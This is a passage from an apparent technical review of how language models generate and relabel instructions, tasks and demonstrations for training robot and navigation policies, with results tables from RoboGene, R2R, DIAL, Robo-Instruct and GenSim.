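| ALFRED | People | 162,000 | 126,005 | 2,627 |
| SCOUT | People, in spoken dialogue | 23,000 | 8,795 | 1,631 |
| Alpaca | A language model | 53,000 | 52,996 | 18,141 |
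| LLaVA-Instruct | A language model | 366,000 | 261,892 | 15,477 |
| OASST2 | People | 42,000 | 39,301 | 35,445 |

Language models wrote none of the seven robot datasets, so the repetitiveness of these datasets is not evidence against generated data. Much of the repetition arises because developers record many trajectories of the same task under the same instruction. Templates and limited props further reduce the variety of the language. Negations and conditions, as in "give me the apple that is not rotten", are rare regardless of who wrote the instructions, and fewer than 2% of the robot instructions contain one.

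The general-purpose datasets allow a rough comparison between people and models. Almost every instruction in the model-written Alpaca is unique, compared with 93% in the human-written OASST2, but Alpaca uses about half as many different words. A generator can therefore avoid exact duplicates and still use a narrower vocabulary. The datasets also cover different subjects, which may explain some of the gap.

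Even counting unique instructions can mislead as a measure of diversity. Language Table has more than ten times as many unique instructions as BRIDGE, but a smaller vocabulary and less varied meanings. Wanna and colleagues measured the variety of meanings by embedding the instructions and counting the independent directions needed to account for 95% of the variation among the embeddings. With one embedding model, the count was 86 for Language Table, 125 for BRIDGE and 33 for RT-1.

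Diversity scores based on sampled pairs of instructions can miss repetition across a dataset. By the average overlap in wording between pairs, RT-1 looks slightly more varied than ALFRED, even though it uses only 49 distinct words. Compression can detect this repetition because it exploits repeated text anywhere in the file. A standard compression program shrinks RT-1's text by a factor of 118 and ALFRED's by a factor of 6.

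Narrow language matters if it leaves a policy dependent on particular phrases. An earlier paper by the same group, *Let's Talk About Language! Investigating Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, tested for this dependence in OpenVLA, a 2024 policy fine-tuned on ten simulated LIBERO tasks. GPT-4o rewrote the instructions to avoid the usual verbs, object names and sentence patterns. For example, "Put both the cream cheese box and the butter in the basket" became "In the basket, place both the cream cheese and the butter". With the scenes and goals unchanged, average success fell from 66% to 32%.

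That fall is too large and too consistent across tasks to be due to chance, even with only five trials per task file. However, GPT-4o's wording was unusual by design, so the result does not show how far success would fall with the paraphrases that people naturally use. The experiment also did not test whether training on more varied instructions would have prevented the fall.

### Ways to raise diversity

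Developers often begin by changing the examples in the prompt, which changes the generator's output but does not necessarily make it more varied. When Fortier and colleagues replaced well-known metaphors with nature-themed ones, the model's answers shifted towards mist, seeds and fog. Conventional examples made the answers more alike, while unusual ones made them moderately more varied. Similarly, a task generator given three examples about clearing dishes will probably write more tasks about tidying. Changing the examples between requests prevents a single set of examples from influencing the whole dataset, but the examples themselves still have to be varied.

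In verbalized sampling, the developer asks a model for several answers with a probability for each, and a program then draws from that list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends this because a request for one answer tends to return the most typical one. The method needs no retraining, and the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists it alongside methods that retrain a model on varied answers or preserve good but rare ones during selection.

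A more direct method is to keep count of what the dataset already contains and steer the generator towards the gaps. RoboGene does this with a "least frequently used" rule:

1. It picks the setting that has appeared in the fewest accepted tasks, such as a laboratory.
2. It narrows the lists of objects and skills to those that suit the setting, to avoid requests such as folding a microwave.
3. From these, it selects a group of objects and a group of skills, favouring those used least.
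4. A language model writes a task using some of them.
5. Once a person has approved the task, the counts go up.

The language model chooses from the objects and skills it receives, so it can leave out those that make no sense together. The counts serve as a simple memory of past tasks. In RoboGene, a separate memory stores human feedback on why earlier tasks failed on the robots. This memory mainly makes tasks more feasible. Removing it lowered the share of successful attempts by human operators from 99% to 85%, but reduced object coverage only from 63% to 60%.

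Novelty filters screen tasks after they are generated. The simplest rejects a task that is too similar to an earlier one, so it misses whatever its similarity measure fails to detect. RoboGene instead has a judge model criticise each proposal, favouring tool use, soft or liquid materials, and long sequences of steps over simple picking and placing. This rewards difficulty as well as novelty. Some curriculum systems use a model to judge whether a task is interestingly different from those already in the archive.

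A validity filter can undo earlier gains in diversity, as happened in PARTNR, so a developer should measure diversity on the tasks that pass the filter. RoboGene updates its counts only after approval, so it keeps prioritizing any kind of task that people repeatedly reject.

### Diversity control on real robots

Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested whether policies benefit from tasks designed this way. They compared RoboGene with human experts, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each of which produced 900 tasks. RoboGene's tasks used 63% of the listed objects and 92% of the listed skills. The experts' tasks used 36% of the objects and 18% of the skills, and GPT-4o's used 31% and 25%. RoboGene's descriptions also overlapped least in wording. Its high coverage is partly a result of its design, because it chooses from the same lists used to measure coverage. The robot results are therefore the more important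 test.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues sampled 150 single-arm and 150 two-arm tasks from each source's feasible tasks. People then recorded 15 demonstrations of each task by teleoperation. This gave 4,500 trajectories per source and 18,000 in total, so all four conditions had the same amount of data, and all the actions came from human teleoperation. The team pretrained the vision-language-action model π0 separately on each set, then fine-tuned each version on five new two-arm tasks with 50 demonstrations per task.

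The policies were tested under five changes: new objects, new backgrounds, added clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. Each policy attempted each task 300 times. The last column gives success without these changes, based on only 20 attempts per task.

| Source of pretraining tasks | Grill skewers | Hang cups | Build blocks | Lubricate gears | Weigh beaker | Average with changes (95% interval) | Average without changes |
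|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 42% | 15% | 2% | 24% | 12% | 19.0% (17.1–21.1) | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 8% | 6% | 26% | 9% | 15.8% (14.0–17.7) | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 12% | 7% | 17% | 7% | 17.8% (15.9–19.8) | 35% |
| RoboGene | 67% | 40% | 25% | 48% | 21% | 40.2% (37.7–42.7) | 48% |

The policy pretrained on RoboGene's tasks led the one pretrained on human-designed tasks by 10 points when conditions matched the fine-tuning data, a gap that could be due to chance. When conditions changed, the RoboGene policy succeeded about twice as often as any other and led on all five tasks. Its success rate fell by about 8 points, compared with 19 for the policy pretrained on human-designed tasks. This is roughly the effect expected from broader pretraining, which should help most when conditions differ from those in the fine-tuning data.

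The intervals reflect only the limited number of trials, not how much the averages would change if Zhang, Wu and colleagues sampled another 300 tasks from each source or repeated the training.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of diversity, because RoboGene criticises and revises its tasks, learns from human feedback, and favours complex manipulation. Infeasible tasks probably do not explain its lead, since the experimenters removed them from every set before recording, and human operators had succeeded in 95% of their attempts at the experts' tasks. Task complexity is harder to rule out. If RoboGene's tasks involved more tool use and longer sequences, each demonstration may have taught the policy more, regardless of how varied the set was.

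In a separate experiment, Zhang, Wu and colleagues removed the least-frequently-used rule, which reduced coverage from 63% to 45% of the objects and from 92% to 50% of the skills. They did not train a policy on this narrower set of tasks. The robot results are good evidence that the choice of tasks affects what a policy learns from a fixed number of demonstrations, but it is still unknown how much of RoboGene's advantage comes from diversity.

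## Training experiments with generated instructions

Inspection can show how many generated instructions are wrong, but not how much the errors matter to an agent trained on them. To measure this, researchers train one agent with the generated instructions and another without, and compare their success rates. Navigation has the longest record of such experiments because it has had a standard test, Room-to-Room (R2R), since 2018. R2R agents move through photographic scans of real buildings by jumping between fixed viewpoints a few metres apart. People wrote about 21,500 instructions for its 7,189 routes, and an attempt succeeds if the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal. All the agents' R2R results below come from buildings absent from their training data.

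### Speakers and followers

Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, trained two models on the human instructions. The follower reads an instruction and chooses a route. The speaker takes the images and movements along a route and writes an instruction for it. Fried and colleagues sampled 178,000 new routes through the training buildings and used the speaker to write an instruction for each. They trained the follower first on the human and generated pairs together, then on the human pairs alone, because the generated ones were noisy.

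The generated data raised the basic follower's success rate from 19.9% to 24.6%. A quarter of the data was enough to reach 22.8%, so the other three quarters added only 1.8 points.

Fried and colleagues also tested two other improvements, alone and in every combination. One was a 360-degree view that let the agent choose directly among neighbouring viewpoints. The other used the speaker at test time: the follower proposed up to 40 routes, and the system chose among them mainly by the speaker's score for how well each one matched the instruction. The generated data added between 4 and 5 points whether the system used neither, one or both of these improvements, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It was still a small part of the overall improvement. The full system reached 53.5% on the R2R test, compared with about 25% for the best earlier system and 86% for people.

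Every generated instruction came with a new route, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra language from the effect of the extra routes. It does show that more data helped, even when the language was poor.

### Poor directions for people

In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed how poor the generated language was by asking 37 people to follow instructions through the same scans. They compared instructions from two speaker models with instructions from a template program, instructions written by people, and three damaged versions of the human instructions. The table shows results for the 340 routes on which they tested all seven kinds.

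| Instructions | People who reached the goal | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-follower model | 42% | 3.64 |
| EnvDrop, a later speaker model | 48% | 3.83 |
| Templates | 44% | 3.48 |
| Human, with objects swapped | 51% | 3.33 |
| Human, with directions swapped | 59% | 3.67 |
| Human, with steps dropped, repeated or reordered | 63% | 3.85 |
| Human | 75% | 4.25 |

People did better following human instructions with altered direction words, such as "left" changed to "right", than following either speaker model's instructions. In buildings new to the models, the success rates for their instructions fell further, to 36% and 42%.

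Common text metrics had hidden this weakness. BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr score a generated instruction mostly by the wording it shares with a human one, so a single wrong direction barely changes the score. Zhao and colleagues found all four ineffective for evaluating navigation instructions. A fifth metric, SPICE, did track people's success in following instructions when averaged over many of them. For single instructions, the best predictor was a model trained to recognise which instructions match which routes, which did better than scores based on a navigation agent's attempts.

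People can also rate instructions highly that are harder to follow. They rated EnvDrop's instructions above the ones with swapped directions, but reached the goal 11 points less often when following EnvDrop's. *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation* (2026) reports an average rating of 5.2 out of 6 for 640 generated instructions that people had already verified. The raters watched a video of the route and saw it on a map, so the score does not show whether someone without that help could find the way.

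Directions that people cannot follow can still be good training data, probably because a partly wrong instruction includes many of the right rooms and objects, and the follower learns from the correct route even when the instruction is wrong. The final round of training on human instructions can then correct some of what the follower mislearned.

### More instructions or better ones

Speaker models improved soon afterwards. *Less is More* (2021) introduced Marky, which bases its instructions on landmarks along the route. People following Marky's instructions on R2R routes succeeded 71% of the time, close to the 75% for human instructions. The gap was wider on Room-across-Room (RxR), a second benchmark with longer routes, where people succeeded 62% of the time with Marky's instructions and 78% with human ones.

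Kamath, Anderson and colleagues (*A New Path*, 2022) used Marky to produce 4.2 million training instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu. About a million were for R2R's training buildings, and the rest were for 491 other buildings. The researchers trained the same agent on several mixtures of data and tested it before any final tuning on human instructions.

| Training data | R2R success | RxR success |
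|---|---|---|
| Human instructions only | 33.5% | 23.2% |
| Human + 178,000 from the 2018 speaker | 41.0% | 25.0% |
| Human + 1 million from Marky | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| Human + 2018 speaker + 1 million from Marky | 40.3% | 45.0% |
| Human + 2018 speaker + 4.2 million from Marky | 52.5% | 55.6% |

Marky's advantage over the 2018 speaker is partly due to quantity, since it supplied almost six times as many instructions. The fourth row is better evidence that quality matters, because adding the older speaker's instructions to Marky's lowered the agent's score by 10 points on R2R and 5 on RxR, even though it made the dataset larger. Kamath and colleagues report one result per mixture, so an unlucky training run may account for some of the drop. In a larger model trained on all the Marky data, leaving out the older instructions raised scores by only 1 or 2 points. They would have been about 4% of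 that dataset, compared with 14% of the smaller one.

The last row shows a large gain with the 491 new buildings, but the new scenes and new instructions were added together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

After final tuning, the best agent succeeded on 62% of the R2R test, which was below the best systems of the time. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to a difference in style between Marky's instructions and R2R's. Marky had learned from RxR, whose instructions average 87 words, while R2R's average 26. Even accurate instructions can be less useful for training when their style differs from that of the test.

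### A generator and navigator that filter each other's data

Dou and Peng (2022), in *FOAM*, let the follower influence the speaker, by updating the speaker according to how well the follower then performed on human-labelled data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel*, turned this exchange into a loop. Their starting point was that 4.9 million generated instructions from an earlier dataset, used alone, produced a slightly worse navigator (63.9% success) than R2R's 14,000 human training instructions (65.9%). The loop works as follows:

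1. A vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the human instructions, describes about 3 million unlabelled routes.
2. A navigator trains on these descriptions, then on the human instructions.
3. The navigator tries to follow each generated instruction. If it retraces the original route closely, the instruction stays in the dataset.
4. The generator retrains on the human instructions and on the generated ones that the navigator followed perfectly. It then rewrites the instructions that failed.
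5. A new navigator trains on the improved dataset, and the process repeats.

The human instructions remain in every round, which is one of the conditions under which a model should not collapse in theory. The loop keeps the number of instructions fixed, so any gain after the first round must come from something other than having more instructions.

| Stage | Navigator success | Generator's SPICE score |
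|---|---|---|
| Earlier generated datasets | 78.6% | 21.8 |
| Round 1 | 82.4% | 23.7 |
| Round 2 | 83.6% | 25.2 |
| Round 3 | 84.4% | 25.7 |

Nearly two-thirds of the navigator's improvement came in the first round, before any filtering. A better generator and a larger number of instructions both contributed to it. The next two rounds added 2 points between them. On roughly 2,350 test instructions, that is borderline evidence of a real gain. The third navigator also started from the second one's weights, so longer training may explain part of its improvement. (The main text and appendix disagree on whether the same was true of round 2.)

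In a separate test that compares quality and quantity more cleanly, Wang, Li and colleagues varied the number of instructions per route in R2R's training buildings. The instructions came from either Prevalent, an older generated dataset, or the team's round-2 generator.

| Instructions per route | Success with Prevalent | Success with the round-2 generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.9% | 73.9% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 75.2% |
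| 6 | 72.8% | 76.9% |
| 12 | – | 77.1% |

Training on one of the newer instructions per route worked better than training on six of the older ones. Adding instructions also helped more when they were of higher quality, but it had stopped helping by twelve per route.

The generator reached a SPICE score of 25.2 when it was retrained on instructions filtered by the navigator. Retraining it on instructions that it had scored highly itself left its score at 23.6, and a filter based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gave only 23.9. Testing instructions by trying to follow them evidently provided information that the generator's own scores lacked.

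This filter may be flawed because the navigator had trained on the same routes it later judged, so it might retrace a familiar route even when the description was wrong. In a check on 783 routes in unfamiliar buildings, the 400 instructions that the navigator ranked highest averaged 25.4 on SPICE, compared with 23.7 for the full set. This is reassuring, but SPICE measures resemblance to human instructions, not whether people could follow them.

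On the R2R test, the final navigator came within a point of human success.

| System | Generated instructions | R2R test success |
|---|---|---|
| Fried and colleagues, 2018 | 178,000 | 53.5% |
| Kamath and colleagues, 2022 | 4.2 million | 62% |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024 | 20 million | 85% |
| People | – | 86% |

The navigators and their image models also improved over these years, so the table does not measure the effect of data alone. Wang, Li and colleagues describe their result as the first to surpass people on R2R, but they mean a measure that also rewards short routes:

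$$\text{SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

Here S_i is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 otherwise, ℓ_i is the length of the shortest route, and p_i is the distance travelled. The navigator scored 78. People scored slightly lower, at 76, because they took more detours. R2R now has little room to show further progress, but there is more room in a version where the agent has to move through continuous space instead of jumping between viewpoints. The adapted navigator succeeded on 64% of that test.

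### Relabelled robot trajectories

Collecting new demonstrations for a robot arm is expensive, so developers usually add language to the recordings they already have. *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) presents DIAL, an early method of this kind. The dataset contained 80,000 kitchen demonstrations, recorded in response to 551 fixed commands such as "pick apple". For 2,800 of these demonstrations, crowd workers looked at the first and last frames and wrote two descriptions of the demonstration.

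Xiao and colleagues used these descriptions to fine-tune CLIP, so that it would give a high similarity score to a description and a pair of frames that belong together. They then compared every demonstration with 18,719 candidate instructions, which came from the crowd workers and from GPT-3. The model's confidence that instruction l fits trajectory τ is

$$P(l\mid\tau)=\frac{e^{d(l,\tau)/\alpha}}{\sum_{l'}e^{d(l',\tau)/\alpha}}$$

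where d is the similarity score and α controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. DIAL keeps every instruction whose confidence exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a demonstration can receive up to five new labels, or none if no candidate fits well.

They tested the resulting policies on 60 instructions that did not appear in training, with 80 attempts per policy. The policy trained on the original commands and crowd descriptions succeeded 42.5% of the time. Adding DIAL's labels raised this to 60%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. The gain was largest on spatial instructions, such as picking up the leftmost of three cans, where success rose from 46% to 68%.

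The recorded motions were the same in both cases, so new recordings cannot explain the gain. Rewording alone cannot explain it either. When Xiao and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, the policy succeeded only 27.5% of the time, and when they had GPT-3 rewrite whole instructions without seeing the images, it succeeded 30% of the time. Both results were worse than with no added labels. It is impossible to tell from the text alone that the can was the left one, and a rewrite that drifts from the original meaning adds an error.

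DIAL's labels also contained many errors. The next table compares several selection rules. The accuracy figures come from people who checked the labels for 50 demonstrations.

| Rule for keeping labels | New labels | Accuracy | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | – | 42.5% |
| Confidence above 0.3 | 17,013 | 76% | 56.3% |
| Confidence above 0.2 | 38,516 | 69% | 60.0% |
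| Best match for every demonstration | 80,000 | 68% | 50.0% |
| Confidence above 0.1 | 128,422 | 62% | 40.0% |
| Best three matches | 240,000 | 65% | 48.8% |
| Best ten matches | 800,000 | 57% | 35.0% |

A policy can therefore benefit from labels even when nearly a third of them are wrong. But the policy trained on the set of 800,000 labels did no better than the one trained without relabelling, even though about 456,000 of those labels were correct, 17 times as many as in the most successful set. Accuracy is probably not the only cause of the differences between policies. When one motion has ten different labels, several of them false, the policy is less likely to learn to use the wording. The rules also select different demonstrations, and many of the gaps between neighbouring rows could be due to chance.

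### Newer relabelling methods

DIAL selected labels from a fixed list and used only two frames, so it could not describe how the robot performed a task. Later methods generate new text from more evidence. The prompt in *Actions as Language*, for example, defines the robot's axes so that Gemini can interpret an increase in z in the gripper's log as lifting. Besides describing what happened, *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) generates counterfactual instructions with matching actions.

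The closest successor to DIAL is a 2026 method from Kuramshin and colleagues, which splits demonstrations into sub-tasks and then rewords their instructions. They relabelled 570 simulated demonstrations and fine-tuned two existing policies, Octo and π0-FAST, on three datasets: the original data, the original data plus the split demonstrations, and the original data plus the split demonstrations with instructions in varied wording. Comparing the results should show how much splitting and rewording each contribute.

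The results are too noisy to show whether splitting or varied wording improves average success. The average for π0-FAST rose from 49% to 50% with splitting, then to 53% when varied wording was added. For Octo it rose from 41% to 45% and then to 47%. The standard errors are 10 to 12 points. On single-goal tasks with reworded instructions, each step had opposite effects on the two policies. Splitting raised π0-FAST's success from 47% to 77%, and adding varied wording lowered it to 67%. Octo's success fell from 82% to 76% with splitting, then rose to 91% with varied wording.

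The comparison also favours the new method slightly, because Kuramshin and colleagues tried several ratios of original to relabelled data and reported the best, while training on the original data alone involved no ratio to choose. They also chose the training checkpoints by test performance.

Larger developers have since applied relabelling to far more data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a policy pretrained on over 100,000 hours of manipulation data that people recorded with handheld grippers. A program cuts the recordings into segments of equal length, and the vision-language model Qwen3.5-27B describes how the gripper and objects change during each one. The labelling took about two weeks. The policy first learns to produce the described change. It then trains on about 10,000 hours of mostly robot data with ordinary commands, because people are more likely to ask a robot to put away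 the shoes than to describe where each shoe will end up.

Xiaomi's researchers tested the effect of scale by pretraining policies on up to 20,000 hours of the handheld recordings. On four household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the policy succeeded 26% of the time without this pretraining, 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000 hours. Recordings and labels increased together, and the same model wrote all the labels. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that more labelled motion helps, but it cannot show how much the labels contributed or whether more accurate ones would have helped.

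### Instructions rewritten to match programs

Some robots act by running a short program that calls built-in skills, such as going to a room or picking up an object. To teach small language models to write these programs, a developer needs pairs of instructions and correct programs. Self-Instruct is a general method for producing such pairs by having a language model write new ones from a few examples. But the resulting programs may require a robot to pick up an apple that isn't there, or to carry two things at once when it has only one gripper.

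A simulator could catch these mistakes, but nobody can prepare a world in advance for every task that a model might invent. *ROBO-INSTRUCT* (Hu, Guha and colleagues, 2024) solves this by building the world while the program runs, starting with only the robot's position. Suppose a program checks whether an apple is in the room, then picks one up regardless of the answer. At the check, the simulator records "apple" as a type of object and decides at random whether one is present. In the runs without an apple, the pick-up fails, so the system rejects the program and asks for another.

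Later calls have to agree with what the simulator has already recorded. If a program picks up the apple and then tells the robot to go to "apple" as if it were a room, the types conflict. Some facts remain undefined, such as whether the room has more apples after the robot takes one.

Hu and colleagues run each program 100 times to cover different outcomes. If every random answer is equally likely to be yes or no, a mistake that appears only after one particular sequence of five answers has a 1 in 32 chance of showing up in a run. The chance of missing it in all 100 runs is

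$$\left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{100}\approx 4\%$$

A program that passes verification may still not match its instruction. For example, the instruction might be to check for an apple, while the program never checks for one. Hu and colleagues keep the verified program and change the instruction. A language model writes a new instruction based on the program, compares it with the original and selects the one that matches the program better. DIAL similarly keeps a recorded motion and searches for words that fit it.

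Robo-Instruct fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on RoboEval, a benchmark of programs for mobile service robots. The models trained on Robo-Instruct's data scored 5 to 13 points higher than those trained on Self-Instruct's. Most of the published scores for deterministic output are multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests a test of only about 80 prompts. Any one of these gains might therefore be partly luck, but all four models improved.

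Hu and colleagues also tested the components separately on one of the models, CodeLlama.

| Training data | Correct programs | Programs that failed to run |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 39.3% | 38.3% |
| Self-Instruct | 52.7% | 20.9% |
| + discard instructions for which no program passed | 57.6% | 23.4% |
| + discard, and keep only verified programs | 63.9% | 14.1% |
| + discard, and rewrite instructions | 59.8% | 23.4% |
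| All three steps | 66.0% | 17.1% |

These steps remove, replace or rewrite pairs, so the gains do not come from having more pairs. Filtering contributed most, with discarding unsolvable instructions adding 5 points and verifying programs another 6. Rewriting added about 2 points with or without verification. The evidence for rewriting is weaker because, in a second test without random variation in the model's output, rewriting without verification lowered the score by about 1 point.

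The last column suggests that verification mainly teaches the model to write programs that the robot can execute, while rewriting helps it write programs that match the instruction. When Hu and colleagues added rewriting to verification, slightly more programs failed to run, but more were correct overall.

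## Training experiments with generated tasks and demonstrations

Relabelling changes only the description of a recorded motion, but when a language model writes whole tasks, the scene, goal and demonstration are all new. A policy can therefore gain more from these tasks, and mistakes in them can do more damage. The cleanest test would train one policy on generated tasks and another on the same number of human-written tasks, with equally many demonstrations. RoboGene's real-robot comparison came close. Most other experiments compare generated tasks with a smaller set or with no extra training, which tests whether additional practice helps but not whether a language model should write the tasks.

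### GenSim's task library

*GenSim* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to expand a benchmark of ten human-written tabletop tasks to more than 100. In these tasks, a simulated arm with a suction cup moves blocks, balls and other simple objects. Each task is a program that loads the objects, positions them and lists the goals, with an instruction for each goal. A scripted expert produces the demonstrations by reading the goals and carrying them out.

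The ten original tasks form the initial library. A new task goes through these stages:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task in words. Its prompt lists the available objects, good and bad examples, and the names of earlier tasks to avoid.
2. It chooses similar programs from the library as references and writes the new program.
3. The system runs the program, which exposes syntax errors and missing objects.
4. The scripted expert must reach every goal.
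5. GPT-4 judges whether the task is new and whether the code matches the description. The system asks three times and accepts the task only if the answers agree.
6. A policy trains on this task alone, to show whether the task is learnable.
7. A person watches a video of the demonstration and accepts or rejects the task.

In a second mode, the developer names a difficult target task and GPT-4 proposes simpler tasks that might help a policy learn it.

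Policies learned the generated tasks about as well as the human-written ones. With 200 demonstrations per task, policies trained on one task each averaged 75.8 out of 100 on generated tasks and 76.6 on human-written tasks. Scores on the generated tasks ranged from 28 for pushing piles of small objects along a line to 99 for inserting coloured balls.

In the human check, three people reviewed 30 generated tasks, taking an average of 5 to 17 seconds per task. They accepted 80%, 63% and 41% of the tasks, so whether a task entered the library could depend heavily on who reviewed it.

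### Instructions that do not match the task

Wang, Ling and colleagues acknowledge that a task can produce successful demonstrations in which the behaviour doesn't match the instruction. In one task, the instructions are to put each cylinder on the stand of the same colour, but the program's goal is to stack as many cylinders as possible on one block.

Most of the acceptance stages cannot detect a mismatch between the instruction and the behaviour. The program runs without errors, and the scripted expert succeeds because it reads the goals, not the instruction. Training a policy on only that task doesn't reveal the mismatch either, because a policy that always receives the same instruction can succeed without using it. Only GPT-4's review and the human check compare the instruction with the behaviour.

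The mismatch can be hard to see. One program printed in the paper describes a pyramid in each of four zones, with red, blue, green and yellow blocks from bottom to top, but its goals place a red, a blue and a green block side by side in each zone, with a yellow block above them. Someone who watched the video for ten seconds might well accept the result as a pyramid.

Wrong instructions matter more when a policy learns many tasks, because the instruction then determines which task it should do. Wang, Ling and colleagues leave measuring this effect to future work. The nearest evidence comes from DIAL, whose policy benefited from relabelled demonstrations even though many of the labels were wrong.

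### GenSim on a real robot

Wang, Ling and colleagues tested whether the generated tasks help outside simulation. They pretrained policies on different sets of simulated tasks, fine-tuned them on 12 real tasks using 205 recorded episodes in total, and tested each policy ten times per task.

| Simulated pretraining | Successes in 120 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 27.5% |
| Human-written tasks | 47 | 39.2% |
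| 50 generated tasks | 56 | 46.7% |
| 70 generated tasks | 75 | 62.5% |

The policy pretrained on 70 generated tasks beat the one pretrained on human-written tasks by 23 points. It did at least as well on all 12 tasks, so luck in the trials is an unlikely explanation. The 7-point lead of the policy pretrained on 50 generated tasks could easily be luck. Oddly, adding just 20 more tasks appears to have more than tripled that lead. Variation between training runs may explain part of the increase.

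The comparison favours the generated tasks because there were 50 or 70 of them, against ten in the human-written benchmark. In simulation, Wang, Ling and colleagues compared pretraining on tasks written by people, by commercial language models and by fine-tuned open models, and found similar improvements from all three. The number of tasks therefore probably matters more than whether people or models wrote them, and the main advantage of a generator is that it can produce more tasks with little extra effort.

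The relevance of the generated tasks also mattered. In simulation, adding generated tasks improved performance on the original benchmark by over 50%, with the clearest benefit when the policy had only about five demonstrations per original task. However, the team had added the generated tasks whose code most closely resembled that of the test tasks. They warn that unrelated or ambiguous tasks can conflict. For example, "pyramid" may mean two layers of blocks in one task and three in another.

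### Hinges and longer tasks in GenSim2

GenSim's tasks required only picking and placing from above. *GenSim2* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to objects with joints, such as laptops, safes and drawers, and to multi-step tasks, such as opening a box, putting a ball inside and closing it. It generated 50 single-step and 50 multi-step tasks.

GenSim2 has to generate a solution for each task as well as the task itself, because a pick-and-place script cannot do things like open a safe. The system renders the scene and marks key points on the object, such as the edge of a lid. GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, then writes geometric constraints on where the gripper should meet those points. A planner computes a gripper position that satisfies the constraints, and GPT-4V specifies the movements before and after contact. Because the constraints refer to parts of an object,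 the same solution can work on boxes of different sizes.

The table compares GenSim2 with RoboGen, which has a language model write a reward function and then trains a policy by trial and error to produce the demonstration.

| Method | Code ran without errors | Task solved |
|---|---|---|
| GenSim2, single step | 94% | 78% |
| RoboGen, single step | 94% | 58% |
| GenSim2, longer tasks built from existing ones | 100% | 68% |
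| GenSim2, longer tasks invented whole, with o1 | 87% | 60% |
| GenSim2, longer tasks invented whole, with GPT-4 | 83% | 54% |
| RoboGen, longer tasks | 76% | 43% |

For single-step tasks, the two systems' code was equally likely to run, so the difference was in how often they solved the tasks. Hua and colleagues attribute this difference to their planner, since reinforcement learning with a newly written reward is more fragile. Combining tasks that already worked was also more reliable than inventing a long task and splitting it up.

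They tested the demonstrations on eight real tasks, with ten attempts at each.

| Training demonstrations per task | Successes in 80 trials |
|---|---|
| 10 real | 29 (36%) |
| 100 simulated | 34 (43%) |
| 10 real and 100 simulated | 46 (58%) |

The 21-point gain from adding simulated demonstrations to real ones is probably genuine, but the 6-point difference between simulated and real data alone could be due to chance. The effect varied by task. The policy trained on both kinds of data never opened the box, while the policy trained only on simulated data opened it five times in ten. The simulated demonstrations covered the same eight tasks as the test, so the experiment shows that extra simulated demonstrations of a known task are useful, but it does not test whether inventing new tasks helps.

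Another experiment varied the number of generated tasks, with ten demonstrations per task, and measured policy performance on four of the original tasks in simulation. Performance fell when the team added a small number of tasks, then rose with a larger number.

### Demonstrations with a generated check and retries

Ha, Florence and Song (2023), in *Scaling Up and Distilling Down*, developed a way to collect demonstrations in which a language model writes the success check and the robot keeps trying until it passes. People supply the task descriptions and the simulated scenes. For a request to put a package in a mailbox, collection works as follows:

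1. The language model splits the request into sub-tasks, such as opening the mailbox and inserting the package.
2. For each sub-task, it names the object or part to handle. Conventional robotics software picks a random grasp and plans a path.
3. The language model writes a short program that reads the simulator's state and decides whether the sub-task succeeded.
4. If the check fails, the robot tries again with a different random grasp or placement, starting from wherever the last attempt left the objects.
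5. The system discards episodes that never succeed, and a policy learns to reproduce the rest from camera images.

Step 4 is important because many demonstrations now contain a mistake and a recovery, which ordinary successful demonstrations rarely do.

Ha and colleagues tested the method in five simulated settings, with 200 trials in each.

| Success rate | Balance a toy bus | Catapult | Move objects to a bin | Mailbox | Drawer | Average |
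|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection without retries | 5.5% | 2.5% | 35.0% | 0% | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| Collection with retries | 45.0% | 7.3% | 82.0% | 3.0% | 31.8% | 33.8% |
| Policy trained without retry data | 67.5% | 38.5% | 32.5% | 0% | 22.7% | 32.2% |
| Policy trained with retry data | 79.0% | 58.3% | 80.0% | 62.0% | 55.8% | 67.0% |

The final policy succeeded about twice as often as the procedure that collected its demonstrations. It could do so because it imitated only the successful demonstrations. In the mailbox setting, a procedure that succeeded 3% of the time produced a policy that succeeded 62% of the time.

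Evaluation used human-written checks, so the trained policies could not get credit for exploiting mistakes in the generated ones. GPT-3's checks were right in 91% of samples, compared with 48% for the much smaller Llama 2 13B, so the method depended on a capable generator even for short programs.

Retries accounted for 35 points of the final average, but they both made successful demonstrations easier to obtain and added recoveries to the data. Ha and colleagues partly separated these effects in the bus-balancing experiment by fixing the training time and dataset size. The policy trained with retry data still led by 11.5 points, which suggests that the recoveries themselves are useful.

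Both policies trained only on episodes that passed the generated check. The experiment therefore measures the value of retrying, but not how much worse a policy would be if its training data also included the failed episodes.

### EmboMatrix and its rewards

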